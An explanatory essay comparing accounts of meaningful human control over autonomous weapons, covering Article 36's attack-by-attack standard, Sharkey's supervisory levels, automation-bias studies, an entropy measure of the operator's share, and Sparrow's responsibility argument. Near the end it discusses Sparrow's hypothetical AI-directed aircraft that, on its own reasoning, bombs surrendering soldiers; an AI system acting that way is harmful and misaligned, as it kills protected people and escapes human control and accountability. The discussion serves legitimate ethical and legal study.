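# Rival accounts of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and what each requires of a design

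## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments, campaigners and philosophers have argued since the early 2010s over whether armies may use such weapons. Nearly all agree that humans must keep control, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that a person approves every attack. Others think a commander still has control after giving an order, or after setting limits before launch and then losing all contact with the weapon. Each of these views requires a different weapon design.

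### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on what a weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated its technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes this point about the American military's categories, which are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets "critical functions". A weapon can perform all of these without artificial intelligence. A remotely piloted drone, however advanced, is not autonomous if its crew picks the target and fires.

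Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, is the usual example of a defensive autonomous weapon. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Its purpose is to stop whatever has got past a ship's other defences. The Navy first installed it in 1980, about three decades before the campaign against such weapons began.

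Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is an offensive example. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that flies over an area until it finds a target, and it homes in on the emissions of enemy radars. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as "fully autonomous" and says a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Harpy can therefore destroy a radar that nobody chose as a target or even knew was there.

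Phalanx and Harpy have been received differently. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes that systems like Phalanx had caused little alarm and recommends finding out why. It also relays the puzzle of why few countries had chosen to deploy anything like Harpy, even though the technology is fairly accessible.

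### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe the human's position relative to a "loop", roughly the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop watches the weapon engage by itself and can override it. A human off the loop (some writers say "out of the loop") can neither approve engagements nor override the weapon after launch.

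A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that operators can override but need not direct. A missile that nobody can call back may count as having a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service classifies certain "fire and forget" missiles this way because a human identifies the target before the missile steers itself there. IAI also calls Harpy "fire and forget", although a human need not identify its target.

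An operator can be in the loop and still have little control, so the three positions do not form a reliable scale from most control in the loop to none off it. Suppose an operator sees a box on a screen labelled "hostile" and a prompt to approve. If the label is wrong, the operator cannot tell from the screen, and the approval adds little but delay. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) base their approach on the premise that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's suggestion, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense.

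In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) describe ways a person can be present without being in control. The person may influence parts of the process but not those that matter most morally, or may lack the information or options to change anything. Even someone whose action makes a causal difference may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do.

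An override helps only if the person on the loop has time to notice a mistake and use it, and that time can be short. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, so continuous fire would empty it in about 21 seconds.

Some argue that the inference also fails in the other direction. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) holds that people can control a weapon they cannot reach after launch if they have limited its use tightly enough beforehand. This claim is controversial, but the loop terms alone cannot refute it because they describe when a person can act, not what the person knows or what the weapon will do.

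### How "meaningful human control" arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control." Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note about unmanned aircraft that look for a type of target and report back to a supervisor. The note described it as "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this would be entirely legal, provided the system properly assessed the requirements of the law.

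Article 36, a British group that works on legal and policy controls over weapons, compared the minister's promise with the doctrine. Its paper *Killer Robots* (April 2013) points out that nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters. If setting a few parameters counts as human control, every weapon is under human control and the promise excludes nothing. The group therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood credits the wording to Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner.

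Article 36's paper set out three requirements for meaningful human control. The people responsible for an attack needed adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator had to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack had to be accountable for the outcome. But Article 36 said the list might be incomplete, and it did not specify how much information would be adequate.

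The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that humans should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. In November 2013, Article 36 asked diplomats what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). Members of the convention, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, with 87 countries present. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* describes the phrase as a major theme of that meeting.

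UNIDIR offers several reasons why the phrase "meaningful human control" spread before anyone had defined it. People with no technical training could use it, it didn't require diplomats to predict how robotics would develop, and it fitted the existing law of war, which already assigns decisions to humans. UNIDIR also doubted that a precise definition was necessary, since treaties already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

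Moyes had deliberately left the meaning open. In a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) explains that "meaningful" mainly signals that someone still has to work out the kind of control required, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague. This is a fair defence of the phrase as a way to open a negotiation, but it also means that agreement on the phrase is weak evidence of agreement on anything else. UNIDIR had already noticed that speakers were dropping "over individual attacks", so one might mean control of each strike and another control of the weapon system as a whole. Some took control to require a human who makes every critical decision, while others thought reliable design could be enough. Five years after the phrase appeared, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that policy-makers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of what it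 meant.

The Geneva talks have since largely replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests this is probably because some states found the older phrase too politicised. States still disagree about what control requires, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharply divergent views at the session that ended in March 2026. Anews reported that in November the treaty's review conference gave the experts another two years and left open whether any new rules would be legally binding.

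### What control is for

People want human control over autonomous weapons for different reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish three ethical objections to these weapons, and control would serve a different purpose in answering each.

One job of human control is to prevent unlawful or mistaken killing. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to use force only when militarily necessary. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines will not be able to make these judgements in the near future. This is an empirical claim and could turn out to be false for some weapons in some places. The United States government has argued in a white paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately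 and with less risk to civilians. Where that is true, concern for civilians may be a reason to reduce the human's role.

Human control is also meant to ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible when an attack kills the wrong people. Appointing a person to take the blame does not achieve this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that blame without such grounds is unfair and hard to enforce in court.

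Finally, some people want human control out of respect for those under attack. They hold that it is wrong in principle to leave a human being's life or death to a machine, no matter how advanced the machine or its sensors are. The Holy See has taken this position at the UN. The objection does not apply equally to every weapon, and it applies only weakly to Phalanx when the gun is shooting at an incoming missile.

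A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier would protect civilians, but if nobody could fairly answer for its mistakes, the problem of responsibility would remain. Adding a well-informed officer who could justly answer for everything the weapon did might solve that problem, but it would not satisfy a critic who thinks no machine should select a human being to kill.

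### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the worry about responsibility its name, though it discusses learning machines in general. Matthias observes that we ordinarily hold the operator responsible for what a machine does as long as it works to specification, and the manufacturer if it does not. Both rules depend on control, which the manufacturer transfers to the operator by explaining in the operating manual what to expect.

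Matthias then describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. This is an accident and no one is to blame. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, learns from experience which ground is safe, and also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on information it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. The argument depends heavily on learning, so it does not obviously apply to a weapon whose rules stay fixed once it leaves the factory. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the question to war by asking whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in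 an atrocity.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich later supplied the definition. A responsibility gap arises if and only if three conditions hold:

1. A merely minimal agent does something, x.
2. No one is responsible for x.
3. If a human being had done x, that human being would be responsible for it.

A "merely minimal agent" can form beliefs, decide and act, at least in a thin sense, but cannot bear moral responsibility. Himmelreich's example is a drone whose commander has ordered it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. It misidentifies a column of surrendering soldiers and bombs them. A human who chose that target would normally be responsible. If neither the commander nor anyone else is responsible for what the drone did, there is a responsibility gap.

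The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible. It also excludes the remote-controlled Mars vehicle, because the technician was driving it. The third condition excludes cases in which a human in the machine's place would not have been responsible either. Himmelreich concedes that the definition is too broad, since it also covers the actions of animals.

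Some dispute the first condition. Wood denies that autonomous weapons are agents of any kind, and Roff and Moyes think that much of the puzzle about accountability comes from treating tools as if they were agents. A looser definition avoids this dispute, under which a gap exists when a machine causes a harm, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. This definition leaves open whether autonomous weapons produce such gaps, and Himmelreich thinks the usual argument that they do is unsound.

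### Five accounts of control

Five accounts try to explain what the demand for control means. Article 36 and its allies, including the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, require human judgement and control over each individual attack. Sparrow holds that a weapon is acceptable only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes and its use respects the people it is used against. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a weapon is under control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and its actions can be traced to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who has a proper moral understanding of it. Himmelreich says that a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs when the commander gives an order and does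 not occur otherwise. Wood locates control in the limits people set before launch on where, when and for how long a weapon operates, with what armament and against which targets.

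## A human decision for every attack

Article 36 asked from the start for human control over "individual attacks". Under its rule, as Roff and Moyes state it, an autonomous weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and a human must make a legal judgement about each attack. Roff and Moyes place this duty at the tactical level of particular fights, so orders given at the operational level of campaigns, or at the strategic level where high commands set the aims of a war, do not count. On this account, a general who approves a week of strikes on enemy armour has not thereby controlled any one of them.

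In a 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic likewise hold that control of "overall operations" is not enough.

### The argument from the law of war

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on the review of new weapons, bases its legal case on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the treaty, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the objective, choose the means, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. They must direct it at a specific military objective, and an object only qualifies as one if attacking it offers a military advantage at the time. They must also weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The group argues that the people who plan attacks are human beings, and that they can only weigh the advantage in the circumstances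 of the moment. A human therefore has to judge each objective at the time of the attack and have some means of acting on that judgement. If a machine finishes one attack and sets itself another objective, no human has made that judgement for the second attack.

In Article 36's view, only the commander applies the law. A weapon programmed to fire at the heat patterns of armoured vehicles is running a process whose results a commander has anticipated. Better sensors would not change this, so advances in technology are less likely to undermine this argument than one that predicts what software will fail to do.

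This argument is less decisive than it looks, however, because a commander who launches a weapon to destroy whatever tanks it finds in a valley has also planned and decided upon an attack, and can claim to have met the treaty's demands. Article 36 concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow limit on autonomous weapons. It worries that armies will stretch the meaning of "attack", which the demand for meaningful human control is meant to prevent. If one attack can last a week and cover a province, a commander can approve it based on its expected overall results even though it includes particular strikes that would be unlawful by themselves.

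The Harvard clinic and Human Rights Watch add moral reasons. Humans can apply broad principles to particular situations, and empathy sometimes stops them from killing. The two organisations also argue from accountability, since a commander who chooses when a weapon fires can be liable for what it hits. Their best precedent is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but permits mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Both kinds may contain the same explosive, but a soldier looks at the situation before deciding to detonate the permitted kind. The precedent gives less support to banning a weapon that could reliably distinguish a warship from a ferry, because an ordinary mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

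### What the human must know and be able to stop

Article 36 holds that the people deciding on an attack need to understand the weapon, the place where it will operate, and the outcome they want, including the harm they want to avoid. They need to know the weapon's target profile, which is the set of sensor features that make it treat something as a target. They also need to know how it applies force, since a heavy explosive endangers bystanders whom a narrow projectile would miss. Understanding the place includes knowing whether civilians are there. That knowledge becomes less reliable as the area grows and time passes, because people come and go and the commander's intentions may change. Terrain also matters, since a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small part of a city.

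Article 36 sets no minimum time for the decision. The human must start the attack while the information is still relevant, and if the weapon runs for a long time, there may have to be a way to stop it. Roff and Moyes say that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process could do the intervening. This is sensible for fast machinery but fits poorly with the rest of the account, because a cut-off that acts in picoseconds is a safety device that gives no one a chance to exercise legal judgement.

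Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, demands more. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) sets five conditions. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack, be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and be able to abort the attack quickly. Sharkey also adapts a scale of supervisory control from research on how people work with machines.

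| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
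| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

Level 3 is what most people mean by a human in the loop, and Sharkey rejects it on psychological grounds. People reason in both a fast, automatic way and a slow, deliberate way, and stress or hurry disrupts the slow way. When reasoning fast, people tend to accept whatever a computer suggests and to overlook evidence that is not in view. In Sharkey's example, an operator takes a man firing a rifle for a fighter, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Experimental support comes from M. L. Cummings's test of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

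Another fault of Level 4 is that the attack goes ahead if nobody acts. Sharkey thinks this default undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

The line between Levels 2 and 3 is harder to defend. Sharkey admits that a ranked list can lead the operator to pick whatever is at the top, so Level 2 can easily become Level 3. An operator at Level 3 with ten minutes, a wide view of the area and an independent source of intelligence also seems better placed to decide on an attack than one at Level 2 with ten seconds and a list. Sharkey's argument appears to depend mostly on how much time and information the operator has. The levels have nonetheless been influential, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a version of them in rules that vary the required level with the weapon and its mission.

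### The design that follows

Article 36 asks for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. Roff and Moyes add that an operator should be able to question the system about its goals and reasoning, that designers should build the interface for its actual users, and that a malfunctioning weapon should not fail catastrophically. Sharkey explicitly requires a means of aborting an attack. The more specific features below are derived from these demands.

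The weapon needs a data link unless the human can make every decision before launch. If it may begin a second attack only on a human's order, it must be able to request and receive that order. Harpy, which searches for radars that nobody has located in advance, would have to contact an operator each time it found one. An enemy can jam the link, so the designer must also decide what the weapon does without it. Under this account, it must hold its fire and then return, land or disable itself.

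The operator should receive live-link imagery of the target and enough of its surroundings to notice signs that civilians may be nearby, such as a herd of goats, not just a box labelled "hostile". The display should also show how old the information is and, if possible, include information from a source other than the weapon's own software, because an operator who sees only the software's conclusions has nothing to check them against.

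The weapon then has to wait for the operator's decision. None of these papers specifies how many seconds, and no single delay would suit both a parked radar truck and a moving car. A designer could set a minimum delay before the approval button works, although a delay alone does not make the operator think. After approving an attack, the operator must be able to abort it for as long as the weapon can still turn away or disarm. If the operator does not respond, the weapon must not attack. That default separates Level 3 from Level 4, and it means that some targets will escape while the weapon waits.

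### What counts as one attack

How restrictive this design is depends on how often the weapon needs a human decision. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* gives an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik. A commander sends out an autonomous weapon against four tanks that guard a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. This could be counted as six attacks (one per shot), four (one per tank), or one (the whole deployment).

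Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, shows that the effect of requiring a legal judgement for every attack depends on what counts as an attack. If each shot is an attack, the requirement rules out autonomous weapons entirely, whereas if each activation is an attack, it permits a great deal of independent activity. Kwik argues that both readings conflict with the principles and practice of targeting law, and proposes grouping engagements by how close they are in time and space. The grouping determines how often the commander's duty to verify the target, or to cancel the attack, arises again. Strikes on four tanks in one column would presumably be easier to treat as a single attack than strikes on four tanks on different roads.

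Article 36 accepts that an attack may involve several strikes on several objects, so it does not hold the one-shot view either. It insists only that the attack have some spatial, temporal or conceptual boundary. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has defined that boundary in practical terms, which is a serious gap in an account that makes the attack its unit of control.

Cluster munitions break open and scatter smaller bombs over an area, and the person who launches one cannot foresee the exact conditions where each bomblet will land. Wood argues that if every strike is an "individual attack", the standard condemns such weapons, even those with no autonomy. That is a good objection to the one-shot reading. But Wood also notes that in law an attack can be a larger concerted effort. Article 36 says the same, so the objection does not apply to the group's considered position. The example is also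 slightly awkward because more than a hundred states have banned cluster munitions, though they did so because of the harm these weapons do to civilians.

Sensor-fused weapons are a harder test. The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that a commander fires over a chosen area. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memorandum to the first diplomats to take up the subject, explains that the shell's sensors search for something that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and that the shell strikes the first match. Tractors and school buses also have warm engines, so the shell could strike one of them instead. Beyond choosing the area, the commander has no say in what the shell hits.

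By the usual definition such a shell is an autonomous weapon, but Article 36 did not condemn it outright. According to the memorandum, if the area is small and fixed and the time short, a commander should be expected to know what else the weapon might hit and to be able to apply the law. One human decision can then cover a search in which the machine makes the final selection. This position is much looser than Sharkey's verdict on Level 5, and it brings the attack-by-attack account closer to Wood's view that people can exercise control through limits set before launch.

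Missiles arrive too fast for anyone to study each one that the Phalanx gun shoots at. The gun's defensive role does not exempt it, because Additional Protocol I also counts violence in defence as an attack. Phalanx therefore fails if each incoming missile requires a fresh decision, but if the attack is the whole engagement with one salvo, an officer who switches the gun on as missiles approach has made the decision. An officer who left it on for an entire voyage would not have decided on each attack, because the gun would go from one engagement to the next without a new order. To prevent this, a designer could make the gun return to standby after each engagement, though the crew might reasonably object that this could get them killed.

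Current practice fits the looser reading fairly well. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also reports a trend towards relaxing the limits on where these weapons may be used and what they may target. Article 36 warned of that kind of expansion ten years earlier.

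### A ban in disguise?

Wood accuses groups like Article 36 and Human Rights Watch of presenting a ban as if it were a standard for using autonomous weapons responsibly. If meaningful control requires a human to intervene before each target, then no autonomous weapon can be under meaningful control, however well it is designed. Wood adds that these groups overlook what else they would prohibit, including anti-missile guns and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* similarly finds a rule requiring a human in the loop very clear for drafting a ban, but notes that it would exclude many weapons already in use.

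This argument is weak as a charge of concealment. Article 36 told diplomats in its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) that it wanted a treaty to require control over individual attacks and, "by doing so", prohibit weapons without it. The subtitle of Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls for a pre-emptive ban. The Harvard clinic's memorandum says that only a prohibition can guarantee control. Wood acknowledges this open advocacy in a footnote, and complains that the groups have also put forward appealingly worded principles that amount to bans. A diplomat who endorses "meaningful human control" because it sounds reasonable may indeed have agreed to more than they intended.

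A principle can be sound even if some weapons cannot satisfy it. If a human must judge each attack, weapons that prevent this are rightly prohibited. The damaging part of Wood's case is the list of weapons that the standard would rule out but almost nobody wants to prohibit. Supporters can answer it by adopting the wider sense of "attack", under which Phalanx and the sensor-fused shell may meet the standard. They must then give up the claim that the standard excludes all autonomous weapons, because it would exclude only those that roam from one attack to another. Sharkey cannot give this answer because he rejects Level 5 outright.

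### Do people who approve targets really decide?

The account requires the human's approval to be a real decision. Several experiments have tested whether people defer to a machine's advice when they should not, a tendency called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore do harm if it gave operators confidence without much understanding.

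Members of the public do not approve air strikes, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten scenarios with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

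In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), which is a sensible response.

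The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people distrusted the algorithm more often than they trusted it too much. The 45% figure seems unreliable, because the study counts anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer already agreed with it.

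The cadets' results are encouraging for defenders of human approval, but the task made independent judgment easier than Sharkey's Level 3 does. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, whereas an officer who approves a machine's selection sees that selection first, which probably makes it easier to go along with. The obvious remedy is to hide the recommendation until the operator has classified the target. The survey also took only 12 minutes, too short for anyone to grow complacent after hundreds of correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the machine may therefore weaken the human check on it. Robert Sparrow also doubts that human oversight can last, because the pace of combat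 will put pressure on armies to remove it.

Accidents in war are harder to interpret. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Sharkey presents these accidents as the result of giving operators only a short time to veto an attack. The Strategist, however, says Patriot will not engage until a human presses "Confirm", which would put it at Level 3. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the army's established practice favoured the automated settings. Requiring a human to confirm each attack gives little protection if the crew depends on faulty equipment to decide what to confirm and has learned to trust it.

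Human judgement can also fail. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and chose to attack. Article 36 could fairly reply that the crew lacked the understanding of the situation that its account requires, but adding a human decision does not by itself guarantee that understanding.

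The war in Gaza has produced the best-known claims about approval times. Israeli forces have used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators took only seconds to decide on a strike that Lavender recommended. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation in *The Washington Post*. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Because the early reports are disputed, they are poor evidence that approval was a formality. But Kahn and colleagues' explanation is not reassuring on the attack-by-attack account if it means that the important choice was a threshold commanders set for many strikes at once, because Roff and Moyes deny that a higher-level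 decision can replace judgement about each attack.

Commanders face time pressure in any case. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used a system called Maven to get targeting information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An army could use the time saved to deliberate longer about each target or to attack more targets.

### Measuring the human's share

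Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, try to quantify how much an operator contributes. Their paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. They calculate how much uncertainty about the outcome remains for someone who knows everything the machine did, and attribute that remainder to the human.

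In their weapon example the machine classifies each object as a target or not (call this Y), and the operator, who has the final word, decides whether to engage (X). The human's share is then

share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the entropy of the operator's decisions and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the machine's classification is known. A share of 0 means that the machine's output completely determines the decision. A share of 1 means that the decision is independent of it.

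Suppose the machine recommends firing half the time and holding fire half the time, and the operator reverses 5% of each kind of recommendation at random. The operator's decisions are still evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the operator follows it with probability 0.95 and reverses it with probability 0.05:

H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286

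The share is about 0.29, even though the person changes only one decision in twenty, because entropy rises steeply when a nearly certain result becomes slightly uncertain.

Random reversals change what the weapon attacks, so they count as causal influence but not as control. The formula measures how unpredictable the operator's decisions are given the machine's output, whether that unpredictability comes from good judgement or chance. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, the highest possible. One who reversed every recommendation would have a share of 0, because the machine's output would still predict every decision. If the machine were wrong about 5% of the objects in each category, an operator who corrected exactly those errors would score 0.29, the same as the operator who reversed 5% at random.

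Douer and Meyer have a partial defence. They claim to measure causal responsibility, which they treat as necessary for meaningful control but do not claim is sufficient. When they apply the model to weapons, they also assume a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is, has independent information about the target, and so would not decide by tossing a coin. Under those assumptions, a share near 0 is a useful warning that the human has only a nominal role, but a high share still needs explaining.

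Their calculations with this ideal operator weaken the case for human approval as a safeguard. They compare how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects when one object in five is a target. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's share drops below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to 0. The share is between 40% and 60% if both are equally good at the task, and between 60% and 80% if both are equally poor, because a poor machine's advice adds little to the human's own judgement. An operator who is neither lazy nor biased will rationally defer to a much better machine, so the human's share shrinks as the technology improves, even when every attack still needs a human's approval.

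The share recovers somewhat if the operator and the designers value outcomes differently. An operator who is much more reluctant than the designers to risk hitting a civilian has reason to override even a superior machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, a large enough difference in values raises the share from under 10% to 40–50%.

Douer and Meyer also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share, because the same person receives the same information and makes the same choice. Sharkey's sharp objection to firing by default can stand despite this finding, because the model leaves out time. It doesn't cover an operator who is distracted, hesitates or loses the connection. In those cases a weapon that fires by default will attack unless it needs approval first, so a designer still has reason to require approval. The model gives better guidance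 on what to show the operator. People contribute most when they have their own sources of information or can choose actions better than the machine can, and an approval button connected only to the machine's own conclusions provides neither.

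## Sparrow on responsibility and respect

In two papers, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks whether armies may use autonomous weapons at all. He does not define meaningful human control, but his answers imply what relation a commander must have to a weapon and its victims. The demand for responsibility comes from *Killer Robots* (2007), and the demand for respect comes from *Robots and respect* (2016).

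Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control, so control matters to responsibility. It matters much less to respect, because a commander with perfect control of a weapon could still use it in a way that shows contempt for the enemy.

### An aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft recognises that the soldiers want to surrender and knows what the bombs will do. It also has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try when the pilot is a machine.

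Himmelreich's drone bombs surrendering soldiers by mistake. Sparrow deliberately excludes mistakes from his own case, because armies already have ways of dealing with weapons that hit the wrong people. He explains in a note that the aircraft's "reasons" may just be an observer's interpretation of a calculation that weighs such things as friendly losses and enemy morale, so the case does not require a conscious machine. This makes the case more realistic, but it also makes someone easier to blame, because a team that programmed a weapon to damage enemy morale without a rule against killing prisoners looks negligent.

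The argument can be set out like this, with the fifth step left implicit in the paper:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot justly bear that responsibility.
3. Nor can the commander who sends it into battle.
4. Nor can the weapon.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
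6. Therefore, an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly by appeal to respect. He argues that the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that an army in which no one does so treats them "like vermin". He also holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical argument is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible for them.

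The premise allows for accidents, which Sparrow calls regrettable failures to live up to the standard. He condemns a weapon only if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. He gives antipersonnel mines as an example, because nobody decides which people a mine will kill. But Sparrow concedes in a note that we readily blame whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction for all the resulting deaths, since that person could expect civilians to die. The same seems true of whoever lays a minefield. The objection that nobody chose the particular victim is closer to the 2016 paper's complaint about respect.

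### Programmers and machines

Programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but Sparrow gives two reasons they might not have been negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may come to act on what it has learned as much as on its original program. Blaming the programmers for what it then does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Matthias made much the same point about the learning vehicle on Mars.

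Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because we could not punish it. He argues that a responsible agent must be a suitable object of blame and punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, restrict its movements or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us. For it to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if we later discovered it was innocent.

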